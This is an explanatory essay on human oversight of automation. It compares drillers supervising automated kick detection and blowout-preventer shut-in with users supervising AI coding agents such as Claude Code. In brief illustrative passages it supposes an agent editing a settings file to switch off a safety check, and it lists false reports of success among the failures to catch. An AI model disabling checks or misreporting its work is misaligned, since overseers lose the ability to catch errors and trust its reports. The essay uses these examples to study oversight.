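# Human supervision of autonomous AI agents in light of research on automated well control

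## Supervisory control, well control and AI agents

In human supervision of automation, a person (the supervisor) watches a system that runs by itself and is responsible for noticing and correcting its failures. If the system is good, the supervisor rarely has to correct anything. The supervisor can go hours or weeks without needing to act, then have to intervene within a few minutes. Airline pilots do this work when they fly on autopilot, as do power station operators.

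Two other groups now have this supervisory job. On oil and gas rigs, automatic systems have begun to detect and stop dangerous inflows into a well while a driller, the person who runs the drilling machinery, looks on. In offices, programmers and others hand tasks to AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a terminal, a browser or an email account. The user may watch every step or return later to check the result. Researchers have studied supervision by drillers for longer, so their work is a reasonable place to look for problems that users of agents may face.

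### How a well stays under control

Rock deep underground has small pores that hold water, oil or gas under pressure. When a crew drills into this rock, the fluid can flow into the hole. The crew holds it back with mud, a dense fluid that they pump down the drill pipe and that returns to the surface through the gap between the pipe and the wall of the hole. The weight of the mud column presses on the rock, and this pressure increases with the density of the mud and the depth of the hole. *Staying in the Zone* (Roberts, Flin and Cleland, 2014), a study of offshore drillers, defines well control as the task of maintaining this column as a barrier.

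If the mud is too light, the pressure in the rock exceeds the pressure of the mud column and fluid flows into the well, which drillers call a kick. If the mud is too heavy, it cracks the rock and drains into the cracks. The column then drops, which can also cause a kick. So the crew has to keep the pressure of the column between two limits, which shift as the drill bit enters new rock.

A kick is an ordinary drilling hazard, and crews train for it. It tends to grow because oil and gas weigh less than mud, so the inflow lightens the column and lets more in. Gas also expands as it rises. An uncontrolled kick becomes a blowout. The main defence is the blowout preventer (BOP), a stack of large valves that seals the well and, on subsea wells, usually sits on the sea floor. Closing the well this way is called a shut-in. The crew must then bring the unwanted fluid out in a controlled way and restore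 the column with mud of the right weight. On 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico suffered a blowout that killed 11 workers and caused the worst oil spill in US history.

The rig crew can't see what is happening in the well, so they have to infer it from signs at the surface, such as more mud coming out than the pumps send in. *Autonomous Decision-Making While Drilling* (2021), a paper from the Norwegian Research Centre (NORCE), calls the drilling process "poorly observed" because most real-time measurements come from the surface and only sparse data arrive from the bottom of the hole.

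The driller makes these inferences in a cabin on the rig, using screens and controls, and works with an assistant driller and a tool pusher, who supervises the crew. The driller has to follow both the well and what people and machinery are doing on the drill floor outside. Roberts and colleagues report that drillers work 12-hour shifts for two to four weeks without a rest day. Automated well control takes over one part of this job by detecting a kick and shutting in the well without waiting for the driller.

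### Supervisory control

The standard name for the driller's new role is supervisory control. A person sets goals for an automatic system, monitors it and intervenes when needed, instead of operating it by hand. The concept owes most to Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a two-day workshop of nine specialists, traces the term to an analogy with managing people. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results for the manager. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff.

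Supervisory control has a strict sense and a looser one. In the strict sense, the computer closes a control loop. Like a thermostat, it repeatedly measures and acts, with only a blanket authorization from the person. In the looser sense, the computer processes raw data for a display or expands a short command into many small actions, but does not react to the results by itself. The two can look the same to the supervisor, who sees and does everything through the computer in either case. A system that senses a kick and closes the valves fits the strict definition, as does an AI agent that runs a test, gets an error, edits the program and runs the test again.

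Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into five steps:

1. planning what the system should do;
2. instructing the computer;
3. monitoring how it carries out the instructions, with minor adjustments;
4. intervening, which means breaking into the automatic process when necessary;
5. learning from the experience in order to plan better.

The steps run at different speeds. Monitoring and adjusting form a quick inner loop, intervention leads back to new instructions more slowly, and learning feeds into planning only over long intervals. Sheridan's later list in *Automation* adds a sixth step, diagnosing what has gone wrong, between monitoring and intervening. This is useful because a supervisor can notice that something is wrong without knowing what it is, and finding out can take much longer.

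The workshop report's simplest example of intervention is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors. At the other end of the range, an automatic safeguard in a nuclear power plant responds to extreme abnormalities by inserting control rods and injecting coolant. Human operators then take the follow-up actions, and they handle less threatening failures entirely by themselves. Automated well control divides the work in much the same way, with the system taking the urgent first action and people doing the long, fiddly work that follows.

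Sheridan applied the idea to drilling himself. Endress reported Sheridan's views in *Supervisory control necessary for future automation in drilling*, ahead of an industry symposium in February 2016. Sheridan thought that a rig that drills a hole without any human interaction was a very long-term goal and that supervisory control was nearer, partly because people can step in to deal with unknowns such as the geology or a deviation in pressure. Ten years on, Havtil, the Norwegian offshore safety regulator (the Petroleum Safety Authority until 2024), similarly says that the human role in increasingly autonomous drilling often shifts from active management to monitoring, assessment and intervention.

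### Levels of automation

The supervisor's share of the work depends on how much the machine does. The drilling industry has a ten-level scale of automation, from fully manual (level 1) to fully automatic (level 10), which John Macpherson, Fred Florence and colleagues set out in *Drilling Systems Automation* (2013). In lecture notes for the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE), Macpherson explains its logic, which comes from the human-factors researchers Mica Endsley and David Kaber. Any control task has four functions: monitoring the process, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. A human, a computer or both can perform each function. Going up the scale, computers take on monitoring first, then advice, then decisions and finally control.

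Pulling drill pipe out of the hole lowers the pressure at the bottom, so a crew that pulls too fast can draw a kick into the well.

- At level 1 the driller reads the gauges, judges what speed is safe and works the hoist by hand.
- Around the middle of the scale a computer calculates the pressures and proposes speeds. The driller picks one, and the machinery holds to it.
- At level 10 the computer monitors the well, works out the options, chooses and pulls, and no step waits for a person.

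Taken literally, level 10 leaves no human supervisor, since the computer also does the monitoring. In practice, engineers tend to keep a person available. *Autonomous Decision-Making While Drilling* aims for a system that makes its own decisions but relies on the driller as a fallback "pilot" when it can't recover by itself. The paper contrasts this with space exploration, where distance may rule out human rescue; on a rig, someone is always available to help. It also distinguishes automation, the ability to control a system, from autonomy, which additionally requires the ability to respond to unexpected situations.

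A single number can mislead, though, because a rig as a whole has no one level of automation. Macpherson describes it as a collection of islands, where steering tools near the drill bit work almost independently while other parts of the operation only get advice from a computer. The scale also measures who does what but not how difficult the surroundings are. *Taxonomy Describing Levels of Autonomous Drilling Systems*, a later paper by de Wardt, Cayeux and colleagues, including Macpherson, therefore scores separate traits, such as the complexity of the environment, dynamic planning and interaction with other agents. According to the paper, a system can work with human operators and still have independent authority to make and carry out decisions, so autonomy does not require the complete absence of people.

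### Knowing and being able to act

A supervisor who isn't doing the task by hand still has to know how it is going. The term for this knowledge is situation awareness, and the most widely applied model of it is again Endsley's, from 1995. It has three levels, each of which builds on the one before:

1. **Perception.** The driller notices that the bit has started to cut faster.
2. **Comprehension.** The driller understands what the change may mean, for instance that the bit has entered softer rock whose fluids are under higher pressure.
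3. **Prediction.** The driller anticipates a kick and gets the calculations and equipment ready.

The same three levels apply to a person supervising an AI agent, who might see that the agent has edited a settings file, realize that the edit switches off a safety check, and foresee that the next faulty change will go unnoticed. Researchers still disagree about what situation awareness is and how to measure it, and one rival theory treats it as distributed rather than held in one person's head. That theory has some appeal for a drilling cabin, where the driller learns much from the assistant driller and over the phone. Still, Roberts and colleagues based their study of drillers on Endsley's three levels, and the levels help identify where a supervisor's understanding failed.

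A supervisor needs both awareness and the ability to act on it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out conditions under which a person overseeing an AI system can reduce its risks, two of which matter most here.

The first is epistemic access, or sufficient knowledge of the situation. The person has to know roughly what the system is doing, what state it is in, what could go wrong, how they can intervene and what each intervention would do. They need to know only enough to recognize a risk and choose an action that averts it. Epistemic access is broader than situation awareness as usually discussed, because it includes knowledge of one's own controls.

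The second is causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference. What this requires depends on the system. A factory robot might need a stop button, while for software that recommends university applicants, it may be enough that admissions staff can disregard the recommendation. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to give the person influence, such as a stop button that doesn't work or, less obviously, reports to an organisation that ignores them by default.

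Their full list has two more conditions. The person must have self-control, meaning they can decide on an action and follow through, and fitting intentions, meaning they want to reduce the risk. The self-control condition fails if watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that a normal person can't help drifting off, however good the screens and buttons are.

Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, also treat epistemic access and causal power as crucial for the overseer of safety-critical automation. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, build both into their definition of intervention, which requires the understanding to see that action is needed and the control to carry it out. They worry most about giving people the responsibility to prevent harm without the agency to do it, an arrangement that looks like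 human control from outside.

### An AI agent at work in 2026

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a convenient example because Anthropic documents its controls in detail. A session starts with an instruction in ordinary language, such as to find out why a website's payment page fails and repair it. The model searches the project's files, identifies a possible cause, edits some code and runs a test in the terminal. It then uses the test's output to produce its next action, and the cycle repeats until the test passes or the model reports that it is stuck. A small repair may take minutes, but users can leave the agent running for hours on large tasks.

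The user sees a running log of messages, commands, results and file changes, with a summary at the end. The permission mode determines how often the work stops for the user. In manual mode, the user gets an approval prompt before every file write and terminal command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an alternative in March, in which the model makes the permission decisions and separate safeguards check actions before they run. By August, Anthropic had made this the default on most of its plans, according to its announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Other modes include one that approves file edits automatically and one that bypasses nearly all permission checks.

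On the drilling scale, manual mode is near the middle, since the computer proposes and implements actions but a person has to approve them. Auto mode is close to the top. The user can still interrupt the agent, type a correction, or switch modes with a keystroke during a session. They can also write rules in advance. Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes* explains that a rule denying a particular tool holds in every mode, even the one that bypasses permissions. In a company, an administrator can disable auto mode for everyone.

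The user of an agent has some causal power over what it does. It is usually easy to undo an edit to a file, but not to recall a sent email. The user's epistemic access is harder to judge. A driller has too few measurements of conditions underground, whereas the agent's user has a complete record of every command. After a few hours, that record is longer than most people will read, and it may concern code the user has never looked at.

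The table matches the two jobs part by part. Some of the matches are loose, partly because engineers can write down the physical laws that govern a well but have no comparable laws for an AI model.

| Part of the job | Driller with automated well control | User of an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Drilling plan, pressure limits | Written instruction, permission rules |
| Monitoring | Screens with pressures, flows and mud volumes | Log of messages, commands and file changes |
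| Failure to catch | A kick that the system misses, or a shut-in without a kick | A harmful or mistaken action, or a false report of success |
| Call for attention | Alarm | Approval prompt or question |
| Settings to keep track of | Which functions are automatic at the moment | Which permission mode is active |
| Taking over | Closing the BOP by hand, then bringing the kick out | Interrupting the agent, then repairing its work |
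| Condition in which things can wait | Well shut in, pressures steady | Agent paused, no commands still running |

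## How automated well control detects and stops a kick

### The pressure balance

Drilling crews that use US units calculate the pressure of a mud column with one multiplication:

pressure (psi) = 0.052 × mud weight (pounds per gallon) × depth (feet)

The factor 0.052 only converts the units. The depth is the vertical depth, because a horizontal stretch of hole doesn't make the column taller.

*DataDRILL* (Arifeen, Petrovski and colleagues, 2024) provides data from a simulated kick. The team used a drillship simulator in Aberdeen to drill through rock containing water and then, at 12,650 feet, into rock containing gas. The mud exerted 7,006 psi at the bottom of the hole, 1,217 psi less than the gas pressure of 8,223 psi. Dividing pressure in psi by 0.052 × depth in feet (657.8 here) gives the equivalent mud weight in pounds per gallon. The mud therefore weighed about 10.7 pounds per gallon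 (7,006 ÷ 657.8) and needed to weigh about 12.5 (8,223 ÷ 657.8) to balance the gas. A real crew would want slightly heavier mud than that as a margin, provided the weaker rock higher up could withstand the pressure.

The instruments at the surface changed as follows:

| Depth of the drill bit | Return flow | Gain in the mud tanks | Pump pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 12,650 feet | 51% | None | 1,730 psi |
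| 12,650 feet | 64% | None | 1,731 psi |
| 12,651 feet | 95% | 1.7 barrels | 1,739 psi |
| 12,651.5 feet | 100% | 5.9 barrels | 1,760 psi |

The pumps ran at constant speed throughout, so gas was pushing the extra mud back up. The simulator took about a minute and a half per foot on average, so the last three rows are only about two minutes apart.

### Signals and triggers

Kick detection mostly relies on these three signals, and each can mislead.

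When a kick starts, the difference between flow out and flow in changes first. In the simulator, the return flow jumped before the tank level rose. Many rigs measure return flow crudely, by how far it pushes a paddle. A Coriolis meter, which derives the flow from the twisting of a vibrating tube, is far more precise. But even a precise reading doesn't show why the mud is coming back. According to *Technological Transformation and Recent Advances in Early Kick Detection During Drilling Operations* (2026), a review of the field, flow in and flow out also differ for a while whenever the pumps start or stop. Some rock also "balloons," taking mud into small cracks while the pumps run and releasing it when they stop, which looks much like a kick.

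The volume in the mud tanks, or pits, is a slower signal because the increase takes time to build up. The volume also changes when the crew transfers mud or a floating rig rolls. According to the review, the alarm typically sounds when the volume has risen by 10 to 20 barrels (420 to 840 gallons).

Pump pressure is the hardest signal to interpret. It should normally fall when lighter fluid enters the well, because the mud becomes easier to circulate. But it can rise at first if the gas increases friction, and in the simulator it rose by 30 psi. A hole in the drill pipe can also make it fall. The review therefore treats pressure as a secondary signal that can support the others.

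The simplest way to turn signals into a decision is a fixed threshold. Safe Influx, a company in Aberdeen, makes an automated well control system that uses one. *Automated Well Control Value Proposition* (Atchison, 2024), a presentation by the company's managing director, gives the typical trigger as a gain of 5 barrels or a 10% increase in flow. The simulated kick would have passed the flow limit at 12,650 feet and the volume limit within the next foot and a half. A 10-barrel alarm would not yet have sounded at that point.

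Alternatively, a model can learn what normal drilling looks like. Arifeen and colleagues used principal component analysis, which summarizes many related measurements in a few combined variables. They fitted it to data from before a kick and measured how badly it reconstructed each new set of readings. They set the alarm limit so that the error for 99.99% of the normal samples stayed below it, and the error for the samples from after the kick exceeded it. They tested the method on only one kick in one simulated well. Because all the test samples came from after the kick, the experiment didn't measure how often the model would raise a false alarm during normal drilling.

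### From confirmation to shut-in

A driller who suspects a kick normally does a flow check before closing the well. The driller stops drilling, lifts the bit off the bottom, stops the pumps and watches whether the well still flows, according to *Evaluation of Automated Well Safety and Early Kick Detection Technologies* (2015). The engineering firms Wood Group Kenny and Blade Energy Partners wrote the report with funding from the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which regulates offshore drilling in the US.

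Safe Influx's system also checks more than once before it closes the well. Atchison's logic diagram shows three checks and several timed delays. The first two checks compare the same reading with the same limit, so a brief spike shouldn't trigger a shut-in. The third compares a different reading with a separate limit and seems to be an automatic flow check after the pumps have stopped.

Atchison and Dunphy (2024), in *Engineering, simulator testing help to integrate automated well control into rig control*, give the order of the shut-in itself:

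1. **Position the pipe.** The system stops drilling and lifts the drill pipe to a preset height. Thick joints connect the lengths of pipe, and one type of valve in the BOP, the pipe ram, has to close on the smooth pipe between them. Drillers call this step spacing out.
2. **Stop the rotation.** The system switches off the top drive, the motor that turns the pipe.
3. **Stop the mud pumps.**
4. **Close the BOP.** The system closes whichever valve the crew selected beforehand. Atchison allows 30 seconds for a ram and 45 for an annular preventer, a rubber ring that squeezes shut around whatever is in the hole.

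Gas keeps entering the closed well until the pressure inside matches the pressure in the rock. In the simulated case, the gauge on the drill pipe, which still contains clean mud, would settle near 1,217 psi. The crew can then calculate the mud weight they need by dividing 1,217 by 657.8, which gives about 1.85, and adding that to the original 10.65 to get 12.5.

The driller enters trigger values that the oil company and the drilling contractor have agreed on in advance. While the sequence is running, the driller can interrupt it with an emergency stop or by switching the system off, and the logic diagram also includes a driller's veto. The driller can still shut in the well by hand, since the automatic commands run in parallel with the normal controls. If the driller does nothing, the shut-in goes ahead. An approval prompt from an AI agent has the opposite default, because the agent waits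 until the user agrees.

The system can also fail. Its controller has two processors that monitor each other, so one can continue if the other fails. Atchison's slides from February 2024 also list "Safety Integrity Level 2", a standard grade for the reliability of a safety function. But Atchison and Dunphy wrote later that year that the system had not yet reached a certified level, because the rig equipment it depends on lacked that certification. A reliable controller is of limited use if the sensors or valves it relies on are less reliable.

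### Holding back a kick with a choke

Managed pressure drilling (MPD) can often stop a kick without closing the BOP. In ordinary drilling, the returning mud flows out into the open. MPD equipment seals the top of the well around the turning pipe and sends the mud through an adjustable valve, the choke. Partly closing the choke raises the pressure in the whole well:

pressure at the bottom = mud column + friction from the moving mud + pressure at the choke

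Adjusting the choke can, within seconds or minutes, make up for mud that is too light. Replacing the mud takes longer because new mud has to be pumped through the whole well.

BSEE describes an automatic version from the oilfield service company Weatherford. When the flow out exceeds the flow in by more than a set amount, the system tightens the choke until the two are equal. It then adds a margin of pressure and holds the pump pressure constant while the crew circulates the unwanted fluid out. The 2015 report called this the closest the industry had come to fully automated kick detection and response.

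MPD can also detect much smaller kicks. JPT's *Early Kick Detection* (2015), an article in the SPE's trade journal, quotes a Weatherford manager as saying that conventional equipment normally misses kicks below 10 barrels, while the company's own system can measure less than one. Because gas expands as it rises, a kick the crew catches early is much easier to handle at the surface.

In one of BSEE's four case histories, which Blade compiled partly from its own projects, a mud pump failed in 2010 at a well about 17,000 feet deep. The chokes closed automatically to keep up the pressure, and only 4 barrels of fluid entered the well before the backup pump took over. The crew circulated the fluid out without shutting in the well. In a case from 2013, the system detected a kick of just 1.8 barrels, but the crew had set the valves around the choke wrongly. The pressure jumped to about 500 psi and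 then dropped rapidly when they tried to correct the mistake, and they had to close the BOP.

A choke can control only a limited kick, because the seal around the pipe has a pressure rating and the equipment that separates gas from mud can handle only a certain flow. In the simulated kick, the choke would have to add up to 1,217 psi to balance the pressure in the rock, whereas the crews in BSEE's case histories normally worked with less than 400 psi. When a kick exceeds the equipment's limits, the crew has to use the BOP. *The Integration of Managed Pressure Drilling MPD and Automated Well Control Technology* (Atchison and Wuest, 2021) describes a way to combine MPD with automated well control. The MPD system signals that the kick is too large for it, and Safe Influx's system then positions the pipe, stops the machinery and closes the well. The companies tried this on a test rig.

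### Evidence from trials and estimates

Most of the evidence for automatic shut-in comes from its developer, Safe Influx. The company compared its system with real drillers on simulators and reported that the influx was typically 10 to 20% as large as with manual shut-in. In an article about the same system, Juliana Bond gives a figure of 20 to 25% and says that the shut-in was up to five times faster.

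A driller has to notice the kick among other tasks and may hesitate, so a machine plausibly lets in less fluid. But part of the difference may come from the settings. Atchison's slides list a trigger of 5 barrels for the automatic system, while 10 to 15 barrels is common in manual operation. If the simulator runs used similar values, the kick was already two to three times as large when the driller began to react. A driller with a 5-barrel alarm might have let in considerably less fluid, though with more false alarms.

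Offshore Engineer's *Automated Well Control System Tested* reports an early demonstration at a Weatherford test facility. Later, Safe Influx and the equipment maker NOV connected the system to NOV's controls, first on a simulator and then on a fully equipped rig in Texas. They imitated a kick by running a second mud pump, and the system lifted the pipe to the right position, stopped the machinery and closed the BOP. The trial showed that the commands work on real equipment, but not how well the system recognizes a real kick among the misleading signals of a working well.

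Safe Influx also claims a reduction of 94%. Atchison and Bhatti (2023), in *Automated Well Control Improves Reliability and Reduces Risk in Well Construction*, call this a reduction in "exposure to human factors", while Atchison's slides describe it as a reduction in the probability of human error. The figure comes from a desk analysis, not operating experience. The analysts divided well control into tasks, identified the errors people could make in each, and estimated the probability of error with and without automation. Because the automatic system takes over most of the tasks, the calculation no longer includes most of the human error.

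This doesn't mean 94% fewer accidents, because a faulty sensor, a badly chosen trigger or a BOP that doesn't close can still cause a blowout. If drillers' errors in detection and shut-in caused half of all blowouts (an invented figure), removing 94% of those errors would prevent at most 47% of blowouts, minus any that the automation causes. In its own cost model, the company assumes only a 70% reduction in human factors and estimates savings of up to 50% in the cost of risk per well.

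The BSEE report has the most cited independent estimate, that early detection and automated response could prevent or mitigate the triggering causes of 54% of kicks. (Atchison's slides repeat it.) The number goes back to a Norwegian study of well control incidents, which sorted their immediate causes into categories. The authors of the BSEE report added up the three largest:

- weaknesses in the mud column or other parts of the primary barrier (22%);
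- unexpected geology (19%);
- failures of kick detection (13%).

They did not check each incident to see whether automation would have helped. The percentages also rest on companies' internal investigations, and the Norwegian researchers had investigation reports for only ten of the 146 incidents registered from 2003 to 2010. Automation can only mitigate incidents caused by unexpected geology, since no detector can stop a drill bit from entering rock with higher pressure than planned.

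In the same Norwegian study, 78% of the underlying causes were organizational, such as poor planning or risk assessment, and only 8% were technological, which is a reason for caution about what automation can achieve. The BSEE report acknowledges that automation can't make up for bad planning, though it may keep the result from getting worse.

Some statistical evidence supports MPD equipment. The BSEE report summarizes a University of Texas study of blowouts on land in Texas between 1995 and 2007, which found fewer blowouts where crews made more use of the rotating seals that MPD requires. Crews tend to use these seals on difficult wells, which should have made the seals look less effective. However, the usage data came from only one supplier and covered only 2001 to 2007. A seal also isn't an automatic control system, so the finding supports closed, pressurized drilling more than automation.

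In a small early field test of improved detection, Shell, the drilling contractor Noble and NOV ran a "smart" kick detection system they had developed on a rig in the Gulf of Mexico for six months. The system only alerted the driller and did not shut in the well. According to JPT, it detected a kick within days of installation. It detected no others during the trial, so the test provides little evidence of how many kicks it would miss. False alarms were still common.

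### What is left for the driller

The companies in the smart detection project also found that only 25% of kicks on deepwater floating rigs occurred while crews were drilling or circulating mud. Another 25% were related to connections, when the crew stops the pumps to add a length of pipe, and 50% to tripping, when the crew pulls the whole pipe out of the hole or lowers it back in.

This is a serious limitation because Safe Influx built its system for drilling first and planned later modules for tripping, cementing and other operations. Atchison's 2024 slides still list connections and tripping under "The Journey Ahead". On rigs like those in the count, a system that only works during drilling leaves most kicks to the driller. The signs of a kick also differ between operations. During a trip, the crew checks whether the well takes as much mud as the volume of pipe they have pulled out. If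 it takes less, something else may be filling the space.

Some kicks are hard to detect during drilling as well. Natural gas can be 10 to 100 times more soluble in oil-based mud than in water-based mud, according to research cited by BSEE. Dissolved gas may produce little sign until it comes out of solution near the surface. In deep water, the gas may by then have passed the BOP and entered the long pipe that leads up to the rig, where closing the BOP can't hold it back. Mud lost into cracks can also hide a kick, because the loss offsets the gain in the tanks.

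The driller also has to notice when the shut-in goes wrong. A study of deepwater BOPs in the Gulf of Mexico in 1997 and 1998 found 117 failures, 60 of them in the control system that carries commands to the valves. BOPs have a lot of redundancy, so few such failures leave a crew unable to control the well, and a later industry study found no control system failure that had compromised the crew's ability to do so. But an automatic system depends on the same valves as the driller, and somebody has to check that a valve has closed and try another if it hasn't.

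After a shut-in, crews on conventional rigs have to adjust a choke by hand to remove the kick. The BSEE report describes this as a non-routine job that often leads to errors. Automatic chokes can help, and Safe Influx plans to automate circulating the kick out.

### Deployment in 2025 and 2026

Companies have worked on automatic well control for well over a decade. The magazine Drilling Contractor reported on tests that the Norwegian oil company Statoil presented in April 2013. Two years later, the BSEE report found that no one had yet used a fully automated system on the US outer continental shelf.

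Such systems are now on sale but don't appear to be standard. Weatherford's product page *Automated Well Control* advertises a system that automates the whole transition from the mud column to the BOP. Oil & Gas Journal's *Kick-prediction framework predicts offshore loss of well control* (2026) reports a 2024 survey of people across the industry, including oil companies, drilling contractors and service companies. Only 28% had access to any form of automated well control response. This is a share of respondents, not rigs, and "any form" could mean much less than a complete automatic shut-in.

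The same article, from March 2026, describes a kick detection system by Louisiana State University and two companies. It combines a statistical alarm, a physical model of the gas in the well and a fibre-optic cable that tracks the gas as it rises. The team injected gas into a test well about 5,200 feet deep and also ran 19 scenarios with recorded and simulated data. In these scenarios, the system missed no kicks and gave far fewer false alarms than the methods did separately. It is advisory, so the driller still has to act on the warning.

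Accident statistics don't yet show whether automatic shut-in makes drilling safer. In Norway, the overall potential for major offshore accidents has fallen steadily since 2005, but the Petroleum Safety Authority's *Causal factors and measures relating to well control incidents on NCS* (2023) found that the contribution from well control incidents had stayed about the same.

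## Why supervisors of reliable automation miss rare failures

Suppose an automatic kick detector works correctly for months. The driller comes to trust it and, with plenty of other work, checks the flow readings less often. When the detector misses a kick, the driller's picture of the well may be twenty minutes out of date.

A driller's trust in a reliable detector is reasonable. If the detector fails once in 1,000 hours and the driller checks it every ten minutes, the driller makes about 6,000 checks for every failure. Each check also takes attention away from the drill floor, where people can get hurt. A sensible person therefore gradually checks less often, so telling people to be more careful is unlikely to solve the problem.

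A supervisor can miss a failure by not looking, or by looking and not recognizing it:

chance of catching a failure = chance of looking in time × chance of recognizing it after looking

If a driller looks in time in half of all failures and recognizes 80% of the failures they look at (invented figures), they catch 40%. An alarm or a fixed schedule of checks can make the driller look in time more often. Recognizing a failure depends more on knowledge, the display and a clear idea of what a normal reading would be. Many studies measure only the share of failures caught, which makes it difficult to tell whether people didn't look in time or didn't recognize what they saw.

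### The ironies and the conundrum

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but then leave people with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate. These tasks include dealing with situations that nobody foresaw.

Automation leaves people to monitor it, which they do badly. According to vigilance research cited by Bainbridge, even a motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An alarm can take over some of the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.

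If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the person can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge also argued that operators come to understand a process by controlling it, so an operator who has only been watching takes over with a poorer understanding and perhaps rusty skills. Much of this applies to a programmer whose AI agent writes code faster than the programmer can read it.

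Mica Endsley, whose three levels of situation awareness the Aberdeen researchers used, later called this problem the automation conundrum. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely supervisors are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when they need to.

More reliable automation can make a system safer even if its supervisors catch a smaller share of the failures. Suppose a system fails 100 times a year and its supervisors catch 80% of the failures, so 20 get through. If an improved version fails 10 times and the supervisors catch only 40%, 6 get through. The improved version could still be worse if the remaining failures are the most destructive ones, or if the company relied on the old catch rate when it decided what the system may do on its own.

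### How drillers notice a kick

How drillers detect kicks by hand shows what they might lose by checking less. The best evidence comes from a group at the University of Aberdeen, whose work a drilling rig operator sponsored. For their 2014 study, Roberts and colleagues interviewed 18 experienced drill crew members and observed 24 hours of well control exercises in a realistic simulator. The drillers built a picture of the well from screens, phone calls, handovers and their own calculations. They compared new readings with it and thought through what might happen next, rather than simply waiting for a number to cross a limit. Expectations and distractions could distort the picture.

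In *How to recognise a kick*, Roberts, Flin and Cleland then analyzed in detail the task of detecting a kick while drilling a subsea well. They worked from three well control manuals and a five-day training course, and three experts with more than 25 years in the industry checked the result. The analysis has 73 components of perception, 59 of comprehension and 43 of anticipation. These counts partly reflect what the manuals emphasize, and a single researcher did the coding. The analysis also describes how a driller should detect a kick, which may differ from what a tired driller does on a night shift.

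The driller's mental picture of the well appears 28 times, and it affects how the driller interprets a reading. A rising tank level, for instance, is unremarkable only if the driller knows that the crew is transferring mud. A driller who hasn't followed the last half hour can therefore look at the right number at the right time and still misread it. In the formula above, looking less often also lowers the chance of recognizing a failure when one does look.

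The experts disagreed about whether the driller should do a flow check as soon as the tank level changes or could first look for an ordinary cause. Roberts and colleagues asked three more experts, who all favoured the flow check. It is a little worrying that experienced people disagreed, because looking for an ordinary cause first gives the driller a chance to explain away a kick.

### The pressure readings on Deepwater Horizon

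The crew of Deepwater Horizon explained away a warning sign. Roberts, Flin and Cleland (2015), in *'Everything was fine'*, applied their model of drillers' awareness to the investigation reports and court testimony on the hours before the blowout.

The crew had cemented the bottom of the well and was preparing to leave it. To test the cement, they replaced some of the heavy mud with seawater, which lowered the pressure in the well, and watched whether anything pushed back from below. If the cement holds, the crew can open the drill pipe, let the pressure drop to zero, close the pipe again and see the gauge stay at zero. This is what they saw on 20 April 2010:

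- **About 5:00 pm:** The pressure fell only to 260 psi. After they closed the pipe, it climbed to 1,262 psi within six minutes.
- **About 5:30 pm:** The pressure fell to zero, then rose to 773 psi once they closed the pipe.
- **About 5:50 pm:** They released the pressure through the kill line, a separate pipe that runs from the BOP to the rig. The pressure in the drill pipe fell to zero and then rose to 1,400 psi over 40 minutes.

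Nobody had calculated beforehand how much fluid should come out. About 3.5 barrels would have been acceptable, but 15 came out on the second attempt. The written procedure also didn't explain what a failed test would look like.

At a meeting around 6:35 pm, a tool pusher whom the others respected attributed the 1,400 psi to a "bladder effect", in which heavy mud above the BOP pressed on its rubber seal and the seal transmitted the pressure to the well below. The driller apparently agreed. Industry experts have since rejected this explanation. The crew could have tested it by bleeding off the pressure, which would not have returned if the bladder effect had caused it.

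One of BP's representatives still wanted another test, this time on the kill line. Pressure on the kill line stayed at zero for 30 minutes, probably because thick fluid had plugged it. The drill pipe still showed 1,400 psi, although two open pipes into the same well should have shown the same pressure. At 8 pm BP's representatives declared the test a success, and at 9:49 pm the gas exploded.

For three hours the crew looked, noticed that something was odd and discussed it, but failed to comprehend it. Roberts and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the expectation that the test would pass, a lack of training in interpreting it, visiting executives in a crowded cabin and deference to experienced colleagues. The failure after 8 pm was more ordinary. The driller was sending the returning fluid to different tanks, which made the well hard to monitor, and the crew seems to have missed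 several further signs. This account is partly guesswork, since key members of the crew died and much of the evidence comes from legal proceedings.

The accident was mainly a failure of manual monitoring. The crew ran the test and interpreted the readings themselves, so the case does not show how automation affects a supervisor. It does show that attention alone is not enough, and that people can keep believing a wrong explanation despite several contrary readings if it comes from someone they trust. The user of an AI agent may be more prone to this mistake, because the agent that did the work will also supply a fluent explanation for any odd result.

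### Does more automation make failures worse?

Experiments can test the effect of automation more directly. The fear is that more automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails. This is usually called the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls.

The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, defended it against critics in 2020. The meta-analysis ranked the versions of each automatic system from least to most automated and correlated this ranking with how well people did. With more automation, people tended to perform better in routine operation (a correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1), but they tended to perform worse after the automation broke down (−0.34) and to have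 poorer situation awareness (−0.29).

The results behind this average vary widely. Only nine of the experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and three of those found no effect. The decline was much steeper (−0.90) where the added automation went from analysing information to choosing an action, though only six experiments made this change and not all of them measured performance after a breakdown. A plausible reason for the steeper decline is that people who choose the actions themselves have to keep thinking about the process. An advisory kick detector is safer in this respect because it only analyses information, whereas automatic shut-in and an AI agent that acts without asking both choose actions.

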